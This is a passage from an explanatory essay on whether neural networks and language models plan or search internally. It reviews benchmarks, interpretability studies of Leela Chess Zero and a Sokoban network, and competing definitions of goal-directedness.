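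*The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) illustrates a typical problem with comparing the two modes. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.8% on competition mathematics with thinking and 68.6% without, but it still generated an average of 1,411 tokens per problem when thinking was off.

The loss from answering first depends heavily on the kind of question. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, compared four open models with the thinking mode off in both cases. In one the models could write freely before answering, and in the other their reply began with the answer:

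| Questions | Free to write first | Answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 83.9% | 74.7% |
| Multiple choice | 77.7% | 59.9% |
| Open-ended mathematics | 83.8% | 32.8% |

Guessing gets about half of yes-or-no questions right, so on those questions the models lost roughly a quarter of their advantage over guessing. On open-ended mathematics, they lost about 60% of their score. Part of the loss comes from the scoring, which counted only the first answer even if the model corrected it afterwards.

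Lei and colleagues also rewrote a set of multiple-choice questions with numerical answers in two other forms. Qwen3-32B, free to write but with its thinking mode off, got 78.9% right when it only had to judge a proposed answer and 52.6% when it had to produce the answer. Guessing explains some of this gap too. But what-to-do questions can differ in the same way. A model asked "Should I take the coast road?" has a proposed answer to judge, while one asked "Which road should I take?" has to produce its own.

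### Plans with hundreds of steps

Planning benchmarks are closer to the questions Yudkowsky had in mind. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new problems in eight domains, including stacking blocks, transporting packages and pushing boxes around a grid. The stacking problems had up to 477 blocks. The models could reason in writing but couldn't run programs, and a separate program checked every plan.

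| System | Problems solved | Solved with scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (search program) | 234 | 234 |

Unlike GPT-4.1, GPT-5 has a separate reasoning mode. The two also differ in other ways, but Corrêa and colleagues think the jump from 20 to 205 probably comes from training for problems that require reasoning. All of these language models are now some generations old, so the figures understate what current models can do.

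In the right-hand column, random strings replace the names of all objects and actions. The problems are logically the same but look unfamiliar. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved nearly as many, but it needed far more reasoning, sometimes up to its limit of 65,536 tokens. This supports the second premise's claim about newness. When the model could rely less on what it had learned about blocks and trucks, it had to reason more after receiving the question.

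Search programs still do better in some domains. Scorpion Maidu solved 31 of the 45 planetary rover problems, and Gemini solved 16. Scorpion Maidu also ran on one processor core and often took only seconds, whereas the language models needed large clusters. The benchmark accepted any valid plan, however long, but conventional planners remain clearly ahead at finding the shortest plans.

### When reasoning text is a search

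In a footnote to *deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization*, Millidge describes step-by-step prompting as bringing out "a very basic direct optimization or planning capability". This description fits only some reasoning text.

Suppose a model writes that A–C takes 30 minutes, C–D takes 30 and D–F takes 40, for a total of 100. Adding up the times for one route is a calculation, however many roads the route has. It becomes part of a search when the model works out a second route, compares the totals and drops the slower one.

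*Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (2026) gives a stricter standard, based on a method in which an outside program organises the model's reasoning. Each node of the search is a partial plan. The model proposes next actions and estimates how many more each resulting plan will need. The program adds the number of actions already taken, and a simulator tests whether the plan reaches the goal. This is essentially A* with a language model supplying the moves and the estimates. Ordinary reasoning text has no such program, but a reader can look for the same elements: several candidates for one choice, some evaluation of each, and a return to an earlier point when a line of reasoning fails.

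By this standard, some very long reasoning isn't a search over plans. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini often solved block problems by putting every block on the table and building the goal from scratch. Much like Chapman's Blockhead, this method works every time without comparing plans, but it usually takes more moves than necessary. The reasoning is long only because there are many blocks.

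In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 1,040 questions about planning problems to open models with up to 27 billion parameters. A statistical analysis of the answers separated two abilities. The first is working out whether an action is possible and what it changes. The second is working out which situations can ever arise, which means covering many alternatives. Written reasoning improved only the first.

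In a further test, the models kept files listing the situations still to explore, those already visited and the dead ends, as a textbook search does. Of the eight models that could use the files properly, seven did no better overall than with ordinary reasoning. On questions about which facts can become true, Qwen3.5-27B scored 56.9% with ordinary reasoning and 70.0% when given a complete list of the reachable situations. When it had to write a program to produce the list, it scored 35.4%, mainly because it described the problem to the program incorrectly.

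These models are much better at following one sequence of steps than at exploring many. That may not hold for the strongest models, since GPT-5 wrote a working beam search for a Rubik's Cube.

It is hard to tell whether commercial models search by reading their reasoning. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) notes that the public version of Gemini's reasoning is only a high-level summary, which could omit abandoned attempts. Accuracy scores don't settle the question either, because they don't distinguish between a model that worked through a long sum and one that compared ten plans. The gains from written reasoning show that models need runtime computation for some questions, but only part of that computation is the search that the strong claim requires.

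### Training a model to skip the steps

If a model reaches good answers by reasoning, developers can train it to give those answers directly. Yu, Xu and colleagues at Meta tried this in 2024 in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*. They had Llama 2 answer questions by various slower methods, kept the answers on which repeated attempts agreed, and trained the model to produce them without the intermediate text. This worked for methods such as rephrasing a question before answering it or removing misleading remarks from it, but not for step-by-step mathematics.

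Deng, Choi and Shieber had more success with mathematics the same year by removing the written steps a few at a time during training. A small GPT-2 model learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy without writing out any steps. On grade-school word problems, which vary much more, a model with 7 billion parameters got just over half right without written steps, well below its score with them.

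As with the chess networks, answering at once does the most harm on long, exact calculations. A network's layers can carry out a single fixed procedure, but they mostly can't handle a varied set of long problems.

Ariel and colleagues found that models asked for a direct answer wrote at length more often when the question was harder. The distilled model also loses this way of adjusting its effort, because it has learned always to answer at once and takes the same few steps on hard questions as on easy ones.

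### Ordinary advice

Most requests for advice, unlike the problem of stacking 477 blocks, call for an adviser that knows the usual answer and can fit it to a few details. Examples include how to treat a mild burn and what to do about a lost passport.

Reasoning seems to add less to questions of this kind. When Ariel and colleagues asked models to combine facts from several supplied Wikipedia passages, the median gain from written reasoning was 0.7 points. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) had models answer from memory, and thinking helped most of them, especially with questions that required several facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, gave more false answers with thinking on. One reason is that with thinking off it declined to answer over 58% of the questions, and declining is often the better response for an adviser.

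Reasoning first doesn't help when a model fails to check the numbers in its sources. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how well models weigh sources of varying quality, a skill that much advice depends on. Three Claude models and Qwen3 32B gave sources with impossible statistics almost the same weight as sources with valid ones, whether or not they reasoned first.

Reasoning can make a recommendation worse. *Memento* (2025) describes a system in which one model breaks a task into steps and another carries them out. With OpenAI's o3 carrying out the steps, the system got 70.9% of its tasks right when GPT-4.1 wrote the plans without deliberating, and 63.0% when o3 wrote them. The o3 planner often skipped the plan and answered the question itself, or wrote so much that it misled the other model. GPT-4.1 and o3 differ in more than deliberation, but Qwen3-32B also planned better in its fast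 mode than in its slow one.

None of these tests measures everyday advice directly, and a test that did would be hard to build because such questions have no answer key. Still, the results suggest that a model can answer many familiar what-to-do questions about as well without written reasoning as with it. This counts against the strong claim as it applies to the kind of advice people request most.

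The claim is better supported for long problems in unfamiliar settings, where GPT-4.1 solved 20 of 360 problems, and none once the names were scrambled. Familiarity matters as much as length. A wedding plan can have a hundred steps and still follow a pattern found in thousands of published checklists, while even a short plan for evacuating a particular hospital may depend on facts that were never included in one.

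## Search hidden inside a network

Chess networks that choose moves without a tree search, and language models that answer immediately, count against the strong claim only if they don't search internally. Training could have produced a search within the forward pass even though nobody programmed one, so a defender of the strong claim can reply that these networks do search and aren't counterexamples.

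### Two senses of planning

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith disagreed about this after Garfinkel reviewed Carlsmith's report on the risk from power-seeking AI. Carlsmith replied to the review that a feedforward network, which passes its input through its layers once, could presumably do whatever people do when they plan a distant trip or design part of a particle collider.

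Garfinkel asked him to compare AlphaGo with and without its Monte Carlo tree search. He saw no sense in which the version without search simulates different moves and uses the simulations to choose, even if enough training could make it play as well as a person. If "planning" covered both versions, he no longer knew what the word was supposed to mean, or why it mattered.

He then separated two senses of planning. In the strict sense, a planner can improve its decision by thinking for longer, without further training. For example, a chess player can distrust the obvious move, keep imagining how the game might continue, and find a better one. In the loose sense, something like simulations only needs to take place and help determine the output. Carlsmith said he had meant roughly the loose sense.

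Carlsmith took the strict sense to also require that the simulations make a lasting improvement to the system's policy. His test was to give a system the same input twice and see whether it does better the second time because of what it simulated the first time. But a chess engine that deletes its search tree after every move would fail this test, even though it plays better when it has longer to think. The strict sense as Garfinkel first described it requires only the ability to use extra time, which is separate from the ability to remember the result.

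A single forward pass can't plan in the strict sense, because its number of steps is fixed. Whether it plans in the loose sense depends on what its layers compute. Garfinkel thought loose planning was conceivable, but only in a network with a huge number of layers, since planning tends to take many steps in sequence. Eight layers seemed far too few to him.

One reader agreed about the eight layers. People often think for seconds or minutes, at roughly 100 sequential steps per second, so ten seconds of thought would take about 1,000 steps. Another reader objected that a network wouldn't need room for a long search, because much of a search's benefit comes from the first few positions it examines. That reader also cited Jones's finding in Hex that training can replace search at a good rate.

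Braun's chess measurements partly support the objection, since half the total gain from search came from the first hundred simulations. A hundred is still far more than the number of layers in any of these networks, though one layer can work on several lines of play in parallel. Jones's result that a trained network can play as well as a search is weaker evidence, because the network might do so without simulating anything.

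A third suggestion in the discussion was that a large enough AlphaGo network, trained long enough, would learn to simulate moves internally, because the simplest circuit that scores well would do so. Garfinkel doubted this, and at the time neither side had examined the inside of such a network.

### Future moves inside Leela

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for evidence of look-ahead in the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, run without its tree search. The version they studied has 15 layers and keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can test which square's list holds a given piece of information.

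Most chess positions don't call for looking ahead, so the experiment used only the 22,500 or so puzzles, out of 900,000, that Leela solved and a weaker version of Leela didn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If Leela looks ahead, the network should contain some information about the rook move while it is still choosing the knight move.

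The researchers' main technique was *activation patching*. They ran the network on the puzzle and again on a slightly altered position, for example with one piece removed. They then repeated the original run but, at one layer, replaced the numbers for one square with those from the altered run. If the winning move became less likely, the original numbers for that square had carried information the network needed. They chose alterations that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's, which makes simple rules of thumb a less likely explanation.

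At the tenth layer, replacing the numbers for the square of the follow-up move (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, which would take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Doing the same to the most important of the other 61 squares, which exclude the altered square and the square of the first move, lowered the log odds by only 0.55, which would take 50% down to about 37%.

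They also found that one attention head, a component that copies information between squares, carries this information back to where the network uses it. This head, in the twelfth layer, often copies from the follow-up square to the square of the first move. Setting the single number that controls this connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero together had a much smaller effect.

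Other heads follow the way particular pieces move. Jenner and colleagues stopped the rook heads from passing on information from h4, except through the link back to the rook's starting square. The network could then still represent the rook's arrival, but not what the rook would attack from there. Similar interventions lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested. Doing the same to heads for the wrong type of piece, or at a random square, made little difference.

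Finally, they trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal numbers, to predict the square of the follow-up move. It was right 92% of the time. The same kind of probe was right only 15% of the time on a copy of Leela with random parameters, so the probe wasn't computing the answer by itself.

Leela therefore seems to plan in the loose sense, at least in these puzzles. A crude stored pattern, such as "sacrifice the knight when the pieces stand like this", wouldn't need a representation of the rook move that changes with the position and affects the choice. But the puzzles were filtered in a way that made them less typical. In 83% of them the opponent recaptures on the square of the first move, compared with 47% before the filtering, and the effects were weaker in the other puzzles. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play per puzzle, and say they didn't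 test whether Leela compares several, which is what they would call search.

### Does Leela compare lines?

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied 609 positions in which Leela was almost equally divided between two good moves. Disturbing the square of one move's follow-up often made Leela more likely to choose the other move. This would be expected if the network weighed the two lines against each other, but it would also happen if the network scored each move separately and the disturbance lowered one score.

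Cruz traced look-ahead as far as the player's own fourth move, with three opponent replies in between. A probe could barely detect that fourth move, though it did better than on a random network. The same attention head that Jenner and colleagues had found also carried information back from later moves, provided the squares followed a similar pattern. This head mattered most in lines that ended in checkmate, while another seemed to contribute more in longer lines that didn't. A textbook search applies the same procedure to every position, so this dependence on the type of position looks more like a set of specialised tricks for looking ahead. Cruz concedes that the experiments can't show whether the network is truly planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

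*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examined 8,648 puzzles that Leela got wrong even though the network favoured the right solution at some middle layer. Look-ahead still worked in these puzzles, and a probe could predict the follow-up move with up to 79% accuracy, but the late layers then overrode the result in favour of safer play. When the researchers pushed the network's internal numbers away from this preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

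In 97% of these puzzles, Leela's value estimate was higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move it chose, so a one-move-deep search using those estimates would have ranked the correct move above the one played. The forward pass looks ahead, but it doesn't reliably compare the resulting positions and pick the best.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* describes how a newer Leela network handles its top two moves. The researchers broke the network's computation into small features and listed the hundred that mattered most for each move. The two lists shared only 7% of their combined features, and under 2% when the network was confident. Features also affected others on the same list far more than those on the other list. So the network appears to assess the moves in parallel, with little interaction between the two assessments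 until the end.

That is a little like generating candidates and comparing them, but the network has to output a score for every legal move anyway, and a system can score moves separately without simulating what follows. In one position from the same paper, White can give checkmate at once with the queen, but the network gave that move a probability of only 28.8% and preferred a pawn capture. When the researchers removed a white pawn that had no part in the checkmate, the probability of the queen move rose to 91.7%. A program that tried each move and checked for mate would have found it with or without the pawn. Leela rarely misses a mate in one, but here the network was evidently balancing general signs of danger and opportunity.

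### Plans in a Sokoban network

Better evidence of internal planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network on Sokoban with rewards alone, without giving it a model of the game or a search procedure. It played better than some programs that had both, and it solved more puzzles when they made it wait before its first move.

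The network's design makes this possible. It has three layers, which it runs three times for every move, and it keeps its internal numbers from one move to the next. The network keeps computing even when the player stands still.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set three conditions for saying that such a network plans. It must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act under their influence. To find the plans, they trained probes to predict from the network's internal activity whether the player would later push a box off each square, and in which direction. The predicted pushes usually formed routes from boxes to targets. Probes given only the board did far worse, so the network had computed most of this information itself.

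They then changed the plans. In specially made levels, the player could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one, and normally took the short one. They added the probe's "never goes here" signal to the squares of the short path, and a direction signal at the start of the long one. The player then took the long path in up to 98.8% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with about 30% for signals of the same strength from random probes. Rerouting a box was harder, with 80.6% success in the last layer, compared with 4.1% for random signals.

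This meets the conditions about forming plans and acting on them. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is mainly examples. In some levels, the network first laid out an obvious route for a box, then switched to a longer one when the first turned out to be blocked. Routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time, which Bush and colleagues think strongly resembles a parallel search from both ends.

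Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied a network of the same design and were more cautious. (Adrià Garriga-Alonso worked on both papers.) The paper defines a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and choosing the best. It found strong evidence of a plan. A probe could predict most box movements some 50 steps ahead, and changing what the probe read often changed where the box went. Changes that would have left a box stuck tended not to work, which suggests that the network takes some account of consequences.

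But the researchers couldn't find a number inside the network that represented how good each plan was, or any sign that it held several complete plans at once. The network also didn't need more thinking time on puzzles where A* had to examine more positions. They conclude, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search by their definition and may instead keep improving a single plan by rules of thumb.

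Even so, the network plans in Garfinkel's strict sense. Six extra thinking steps at the start raised its success rate by 4.7% with no change to its parameters. The plan decoded by the probes became longer and more accurate with each step. The extra steps helped most in puzzles with long solutions. In puzzles that the network solved only with the extra steps, without them it pushed the first box onto its target about four moves too early and blocked the other boxes.

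The network can also gain extra planning time through its own moves. Early in a puzzle, the player sometimes walks in a circle back to the same square without touching a box, although every step carries a small penalty. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the plan improved faster during these circles than at comparable moments. When they made the player wait for six steps first, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared.

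Waiting more than 16 steps made the results slightly worse. The researchers also adapted the network to larger boards and tested it on simple but long zigzag corridors. It solved every board up to 15 squares wide and none wider, however long it waited. A conventional search would eventually get through a corridor of any length.

The Sokoban results show that a system can plan in the strict sense without searching. A system that repeatedly corrects one plan gets better with time, just as a system that compares many plans does. So Garfinkel's test can show that a network benefits from more time, but not what it does with that time.

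### How much search fits into a fixed number of layers

If a network searches within one forward pass, it has to spread the steps across its layers, and more layers should allow a deeper search. Ruoss and colleagues tested the effect of depth on chess with small networks of about 9 million parameters. They kept the number of parameters the same and made the deeper networks narrower:

| Layers | Puzzles solved | Agreement with Stockfish's best move |
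|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.7% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 40.5% | 44.3% |
| 8 | 79.5% | 60.7% |
| 16 | 81.3% | 61.6% |
| 32 | 79.5% | 61.2% |

Performance improves greatly up to eight layers and levels off at around 16. The four-layer network did worse than the two-layer one, which suggests something besides depth, such as luck in training, also affects these figures.

The experiment shows that a small chess network needs several steps in sequence, and that adding more soon stops helping. The levelling off doesn't show where internal search runs out, because the 32-layer network had to be much narrower than the others to keep the same size, and the lost width may have cancelled out any benefit from the extra steps. A larger network might use 32 layers well. The rise up to eight layers doesn't show that the networks search, either, because deeper networks are also better at recognising images, which involves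 no looking ahead at moves.

Leela shows a similar pattern within a single network, with playing strength increasing in later layers. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reports that moves read off halfway through its 15 layers play at a rating of about 1,030. The rating is 1,670 one layer before the end and 2,268 at the end. The last few layers evidently contribute a lot to playing strength, though part of the jump may come from putting earlier results into a form that the output can use, since the network is trained to produce moves only from its last layer.

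Millidge argued in *deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization* that present architectures make powerful internal search "quite challenging". A forward pass has a fixed length, doesn't loop, and has no natural way to branch as a tree search does. He was unsure about this, and thought larger or better networks might change it. He also distinguished search within one forward pass from search spread over many, where each pass produces something the next can use. A language model that writes out its reasoning could search in the second way, and the Sokoban network could too, in a different form.

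One reader replied that Millidge was too confident that a direct optimizer needs loops and branches. The reader argued that this idea comes from textbook graph search, and that nobody really knows what else might work because the range of possible feedforward networks is enormous. The reader added that language models are rather good at imitating people who plan and optimize, which suggests that something close to search happens within the forward pass.

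The first part of this reply is right. Leela looks several moves ahead within 15 layers, without a loop, and a network can extend many routes at once by joining shorter ones, as the work on fixed depth showed. The point about imitation is weaker. A model that writes a plan runs a forward pass for every token, so a good plan is weak evidence of what any single pass can do, and much of the plan may imitate plans in the training data.

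Millidge's conclusion still holds if the emphasis is on the word "powerful". The look-ahead that researchers have found in Leela covers a handful of lines and fades by the player's fourth move, whereas the complete engine examines hundreds of positions or more and becomes much stronger as a result. Adding an external search would help far less if the forward pass already contained one of that quality. A defender of the strong claim can fairly say that the best chess networks look ahead when asked for a move, but these studies have not produced evidence that the networks' strength depends on internal search in the full sense.

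### Telling a search from a stored pattern

Good answers can't show that a network searches internally, because a policy with enough training could give the same answers without searching. Finding a future move represented inside the network isn't enough either. A chess player who has memorized an opening knows the next four moves without comparing them with alternatives.

The most convincing evidence of search would come from a network that represents two lines of play for the same decision and a separate estimate of how good each one is. Researchers could change only the estimate for one line. If the network switched to the other line, and did so in many kinds of position, it would be hard to deny that it was choosing by comparing outcomes. Cruz's experiments come close, but they disturb everything stored at a square, which could damage the representation of a move as easily as its evaluation.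 Taufeeque and colleagues looked for such estimates in the Sokoban network and found none.

Testing the network on unfamiliar cases would also help. If it had learned to give directions only from maps that included the road between D and E, researchers could remove that road and see whether the network still sends a driver in D to E, as the outdated table of towns would. Cruz proposes a similar test for chess, with slightly changed rules. A network that passed could still have learned a general rule about missing roads rather than to search, so researchers would also have to look inside it for the two routes and their times, 40 minutes by the direct road and 35 through E, and check that the route through E disappears when the road is removed.

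## Whether a policy without search counts as goal-directed

Leela's policy network looks a few moves ahead in some positions, but nobody has shown that it chooses its moves by comparing outcomes. It plays well enough to beat almost any human at fast chess, and most people who watched it would say it is trying to win. If they are right, a system can pursue a goal without searching for ways to reach it, so learning that an adviser doesn't search is less reassuring than it sounds.

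Researchers have defined goal-directedness in at least four ways, and the definitions differ on whether a policy without search qualifies. Four cases show the differences: the Leela chess engine with its tree search, Leela's policy network alone, an imaginary table that lists the best move for every chess position, and a language model that gives advice.

### Searching for a high score

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an *optimizer* as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". The paper distinguishes a system's goal, which the system optimizes for, from its purpose, which somebody else optimized it to serve. A bottle cap has a purpose, since a designer shaped it to keep water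 in the bottle, but it has no goal because it runs no optimization algorithm.

By this definition, one program can be an optimizer and another not, even if they always play the same moves, because only the internal process matters. The complete Leela engine is an optimizer because it examines moves and scores the positions they lead to, while the table is not because it only retrieves an entry. On present evidence, the policy network isn't one either, because nobody has found separate estimates inside it that decide between lines of play. A language model qualifies when it writes out several plans and compares them by the user's standard. When it answers immediately, nobody can tell whether it qualifies without examining its internal process.

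Hubinger and colleagues are ultimately worried about systems that push the world towards a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that search is enough to produce coherent objectives, but concede in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. The Sokoban network gives a reason to doubt that it is necessary. The network seems to keep improving a single plan instead of comparing several, so strictly speaking it isn't an optimizer under their definition, yet it forms plans, corrects them and gets the boxes to their targets. There may be other ways of pursuing goals that the definition also leaves out.

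### Reaching the same outcome despite obstacles

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), Nate Soares says that an AI wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it causes that outcome from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacles, whatever mechanism produces the behavior. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people might start talking about its goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in.

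In one of his examples, a chess AI that wins however its opponent moves also reliably steers the board into positions where the opponent is in checkmate. The complete engine and the table therefore both want to win in this sense. The policy network does too, though less reliably, since it fails to complete about two fifths of mates in five.

Soares treats wanting as a matter of degree. He has to, because even a marble in a bowl returns to the bottom from many starting points and after many kinds of nudge. The criterion is informative only when the obstacles are so varied that no simple mechanism could handle them all.

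A language model that sends one reply doesn't steer anything, because it has no chance to respond to obstacles. But if a driver reports each closed road and the model suggests a new route each time until she arrives in F, the driver and the model together meet the criterion. It is hard to say how much of that goal-directedness belongs to the model.

### Predicting behaviour from a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a different standard, under which people are justified in attributing goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps them predict its behaviour. He used the term *intentional stance* for predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

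Orseau, McGregor and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this into a calculation. An observer compares two kinds of description. A *device* description states directly which output follows each input. An *agent* description states a goal and assumes that the system pursues it, perhaps with some mistakes. If both kinds are equally likely beforehand,

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

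Here M_g is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over possible goals, and M_d is its probability averaged over possible input–output rules.

For example, in the table of six towns, two roads leave A, three leave B, four leave C, four leave D and three leave E, so there are 2 × 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 288 ways to fill in the five rows. If all of them are equally likely, M_d is 1/288. There are six possible destinations, and an error-free driver heading for F would make exactly the choices in the table, so M_g is 1/6. The probability that the table is an agent is then (1/6) / (1/6 + 1/288), or about 98%. This assumes the observer already has a map and a way to find fast routes, which makes "it goes to F" a very short description.

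The difference in length between a mechanical description and an intentional one is much larger for a neural network. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go at a high level without tree search. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while saying that it wants to win at Go takes only a few words. They conclude that there can be a strong case for taking the intentional stance toward a system even if it merely reacts to its input.

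MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replaced the choice between agent and device with a score, which they call *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. For a known objective, one can write it as

MEG = max over β of E[ Σ ( ln π_β(a | s) − ln(1/k) ) ]

The sum runs over the system's decisions, and k is the number of actions available at each one. The model policy π_β gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β · Q(s, a)). With β = 0 it acts at random, and as β grows it picks the best action more reliably. When there are several decisions in a row, Q is calculated as if the later ones follow the same imperfect policy. The score measures how much better this model predicts the system's actions than random guessing does.

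In the paper's example, a mouse smells whether some cheese is to its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting model also moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, and its average log probability for the mouse's actual moves is −0.50. Random guessing gets −0.69, so the MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions.

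A driver who follows the table from A to F makes four decisions, in A, C, D and E. If each road out of a town counts as one action, her score is ln 2 + ln 4 + ln 4 + ln 3, or about 4.56, again the maximum. A driver who works out the same route with Dijkstra's algorithm gets the same score, because MEG depends only on behaviour. We therefore can't use it to tell whether a driver searched for the route or looked it up.

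The measure gives a policy a lower score when success is easy. MacDermott and colleagues computed the score of optimal policies in a small grid world where the target was between one and four squares long. The score for pursuing the actual reward was 37.8 with a one-square target and 18.9 with a four-square one. When many policies would do well, a policy's success is weak evidence that it is pursuing the goal. For the same reason, an adviser would score lower if its users usually got what they wanted whatever it told them.

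A policy's goal-directedness score depends heavily on which outcome is chosen. If the objective can be chosen freely enough, any policy without randomness gets the maximum score for pursuing its own outputs, because some objective rewards exactly what it does. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point about the bottle cap, which perfectly maximizes the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it writes would reveal little. One has to pick something in the world that the text affects, such as whether the driver gets to F.

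A low score may also reflect a lack of skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, correct for this by comparing a system's results with what its own abilities would allow:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

The models' abilities were estimated by testing each part of a task separately. One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of their heights. Models that could estimate a single block's height well often took too few measurements when estimating heights was only one step in the task. Most of the models, which are from 2025 or earlier, were not fully goal-directed.

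This measure ranks the chess players oddly. In the puzzles that Leela's policy network failed, its own value estimates were nearly always higher for the right move than for the one it played. The network therefore has abilities it doesn't use, and might score below one. The perfect table has no unused abilities and would score exactly one. This suggests that the measure captures effort better than it captures having a goal.

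*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines both the behaviour and the internal activity of a language model moving to a goal in a grid world. Compared with the best possible moves, the model's moves got worse as the task got harder, but it coped with changes that left the difficulty the same. Its internal activity contained a rough map of its own position and the goal's, and its actions were broadly consistent with that map. When the model reasoned before moving, its internal activity shifted away from the map and towards the next action. Evidence like this can't settle whether the model searches, but it counts against the model only reacting to surface features of the text.

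Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think that no measure of this kind can be objective. In their example, a mouse in a maze may want a particular piece of cheese, any cheese or an end to hunger, and all three goals predict the same path. They also replace the cheese with a black hole, which swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, and argue that whether the mouse is pursuing the black hole depends on how the observer sets up the model. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) likewise holds that there are usually many ways to interpret a system as an agent, and doubts that one can in principle distinguish agents from everything else by their behaviour.

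The question of whether a policy is goal-directed seems to have no answer until someone specifies the goal and the alternatives. But once an observer has chosen winning at chess as the outcome, Leela's policy does in fact pursue it more reliably than a random player does. Goals that predict the same behaviour in one maze can also predict different behaviour in another, so an experimenter can test between them by offering the mouse a different piece of cheese.

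### Adapting when actions have different effects

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) make this kind of experiment part of their definition of an agent, which is a system that would change its policy if it found that its actions had different effects. A measure that considers only what a system actually does may count a rock that perfectly blocks a pipe as an agent. But the rock wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't blocking the pipe for a reason.

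The example is again a mouse, now on slippery ice. Cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse reaches the side it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips with probability 0.75, choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.30. A mouse that learns about the change and switches to the left gets the cheese with probability 0.70 again, and it counts as an agent by this definition.

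A thermostat fails the test for agency because it would keep switching the heater on in a cold room even if someone had turned the heater into a cooler. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to machine learning. A policy whose training has ended generally isn't an agent, because it won't adapt when its actions start to have different effects. The policy and its training process together are an agent, because training with the new effects would have produced a different policy.

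That puts Leela's policy network in the same category as the thermostat. If pawns could move backwards, the network would still give the same move probabilities. The complete engine could explore backward pawn moves if someone changed its rules, but its prior and value estimates would still come from ordinary chess.

A language model's parameters are as fixed as Leela's, but if a user tells it that the road from D to E has closed, it may recommend the direct road from D to F. The definition requires the system to find out about the change, which a language model can do from its input. So a network with fixed parameters can still adapt its response. Kenton and colleagues say only that learned policies "in general" aren't agents, which leaves room for exceptions.

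MacDermott, who worked on both papers, and his colleagues later criticised the definition for giving different answers about the same mouse depending on how someone draws the causal diagram. They also preferred to measure goal-directedness by degree rather than give a yes-or-no answer. But they acknowledge that MEG measures behaviour only in the usual conditions, and that testing responses to changed conditions could help separate true goals from ones that merely happen to fit, so the two approaches work better together.

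Applied to the four cases, the definitions give these answers:

| Criterion | Engine with search | Policy network alone | Table of best moves | Language model giving advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for a high score on an explicit objective | Yes | Not on present evidence | No | Sometimes, when it reasons in writing |
| Reaches the same outcome despite obstacles | Yes | Yes, less reliably | Yes | Only with someone who acts and reports back |
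| Behaves as if maximizing some objective | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the outcome measured |
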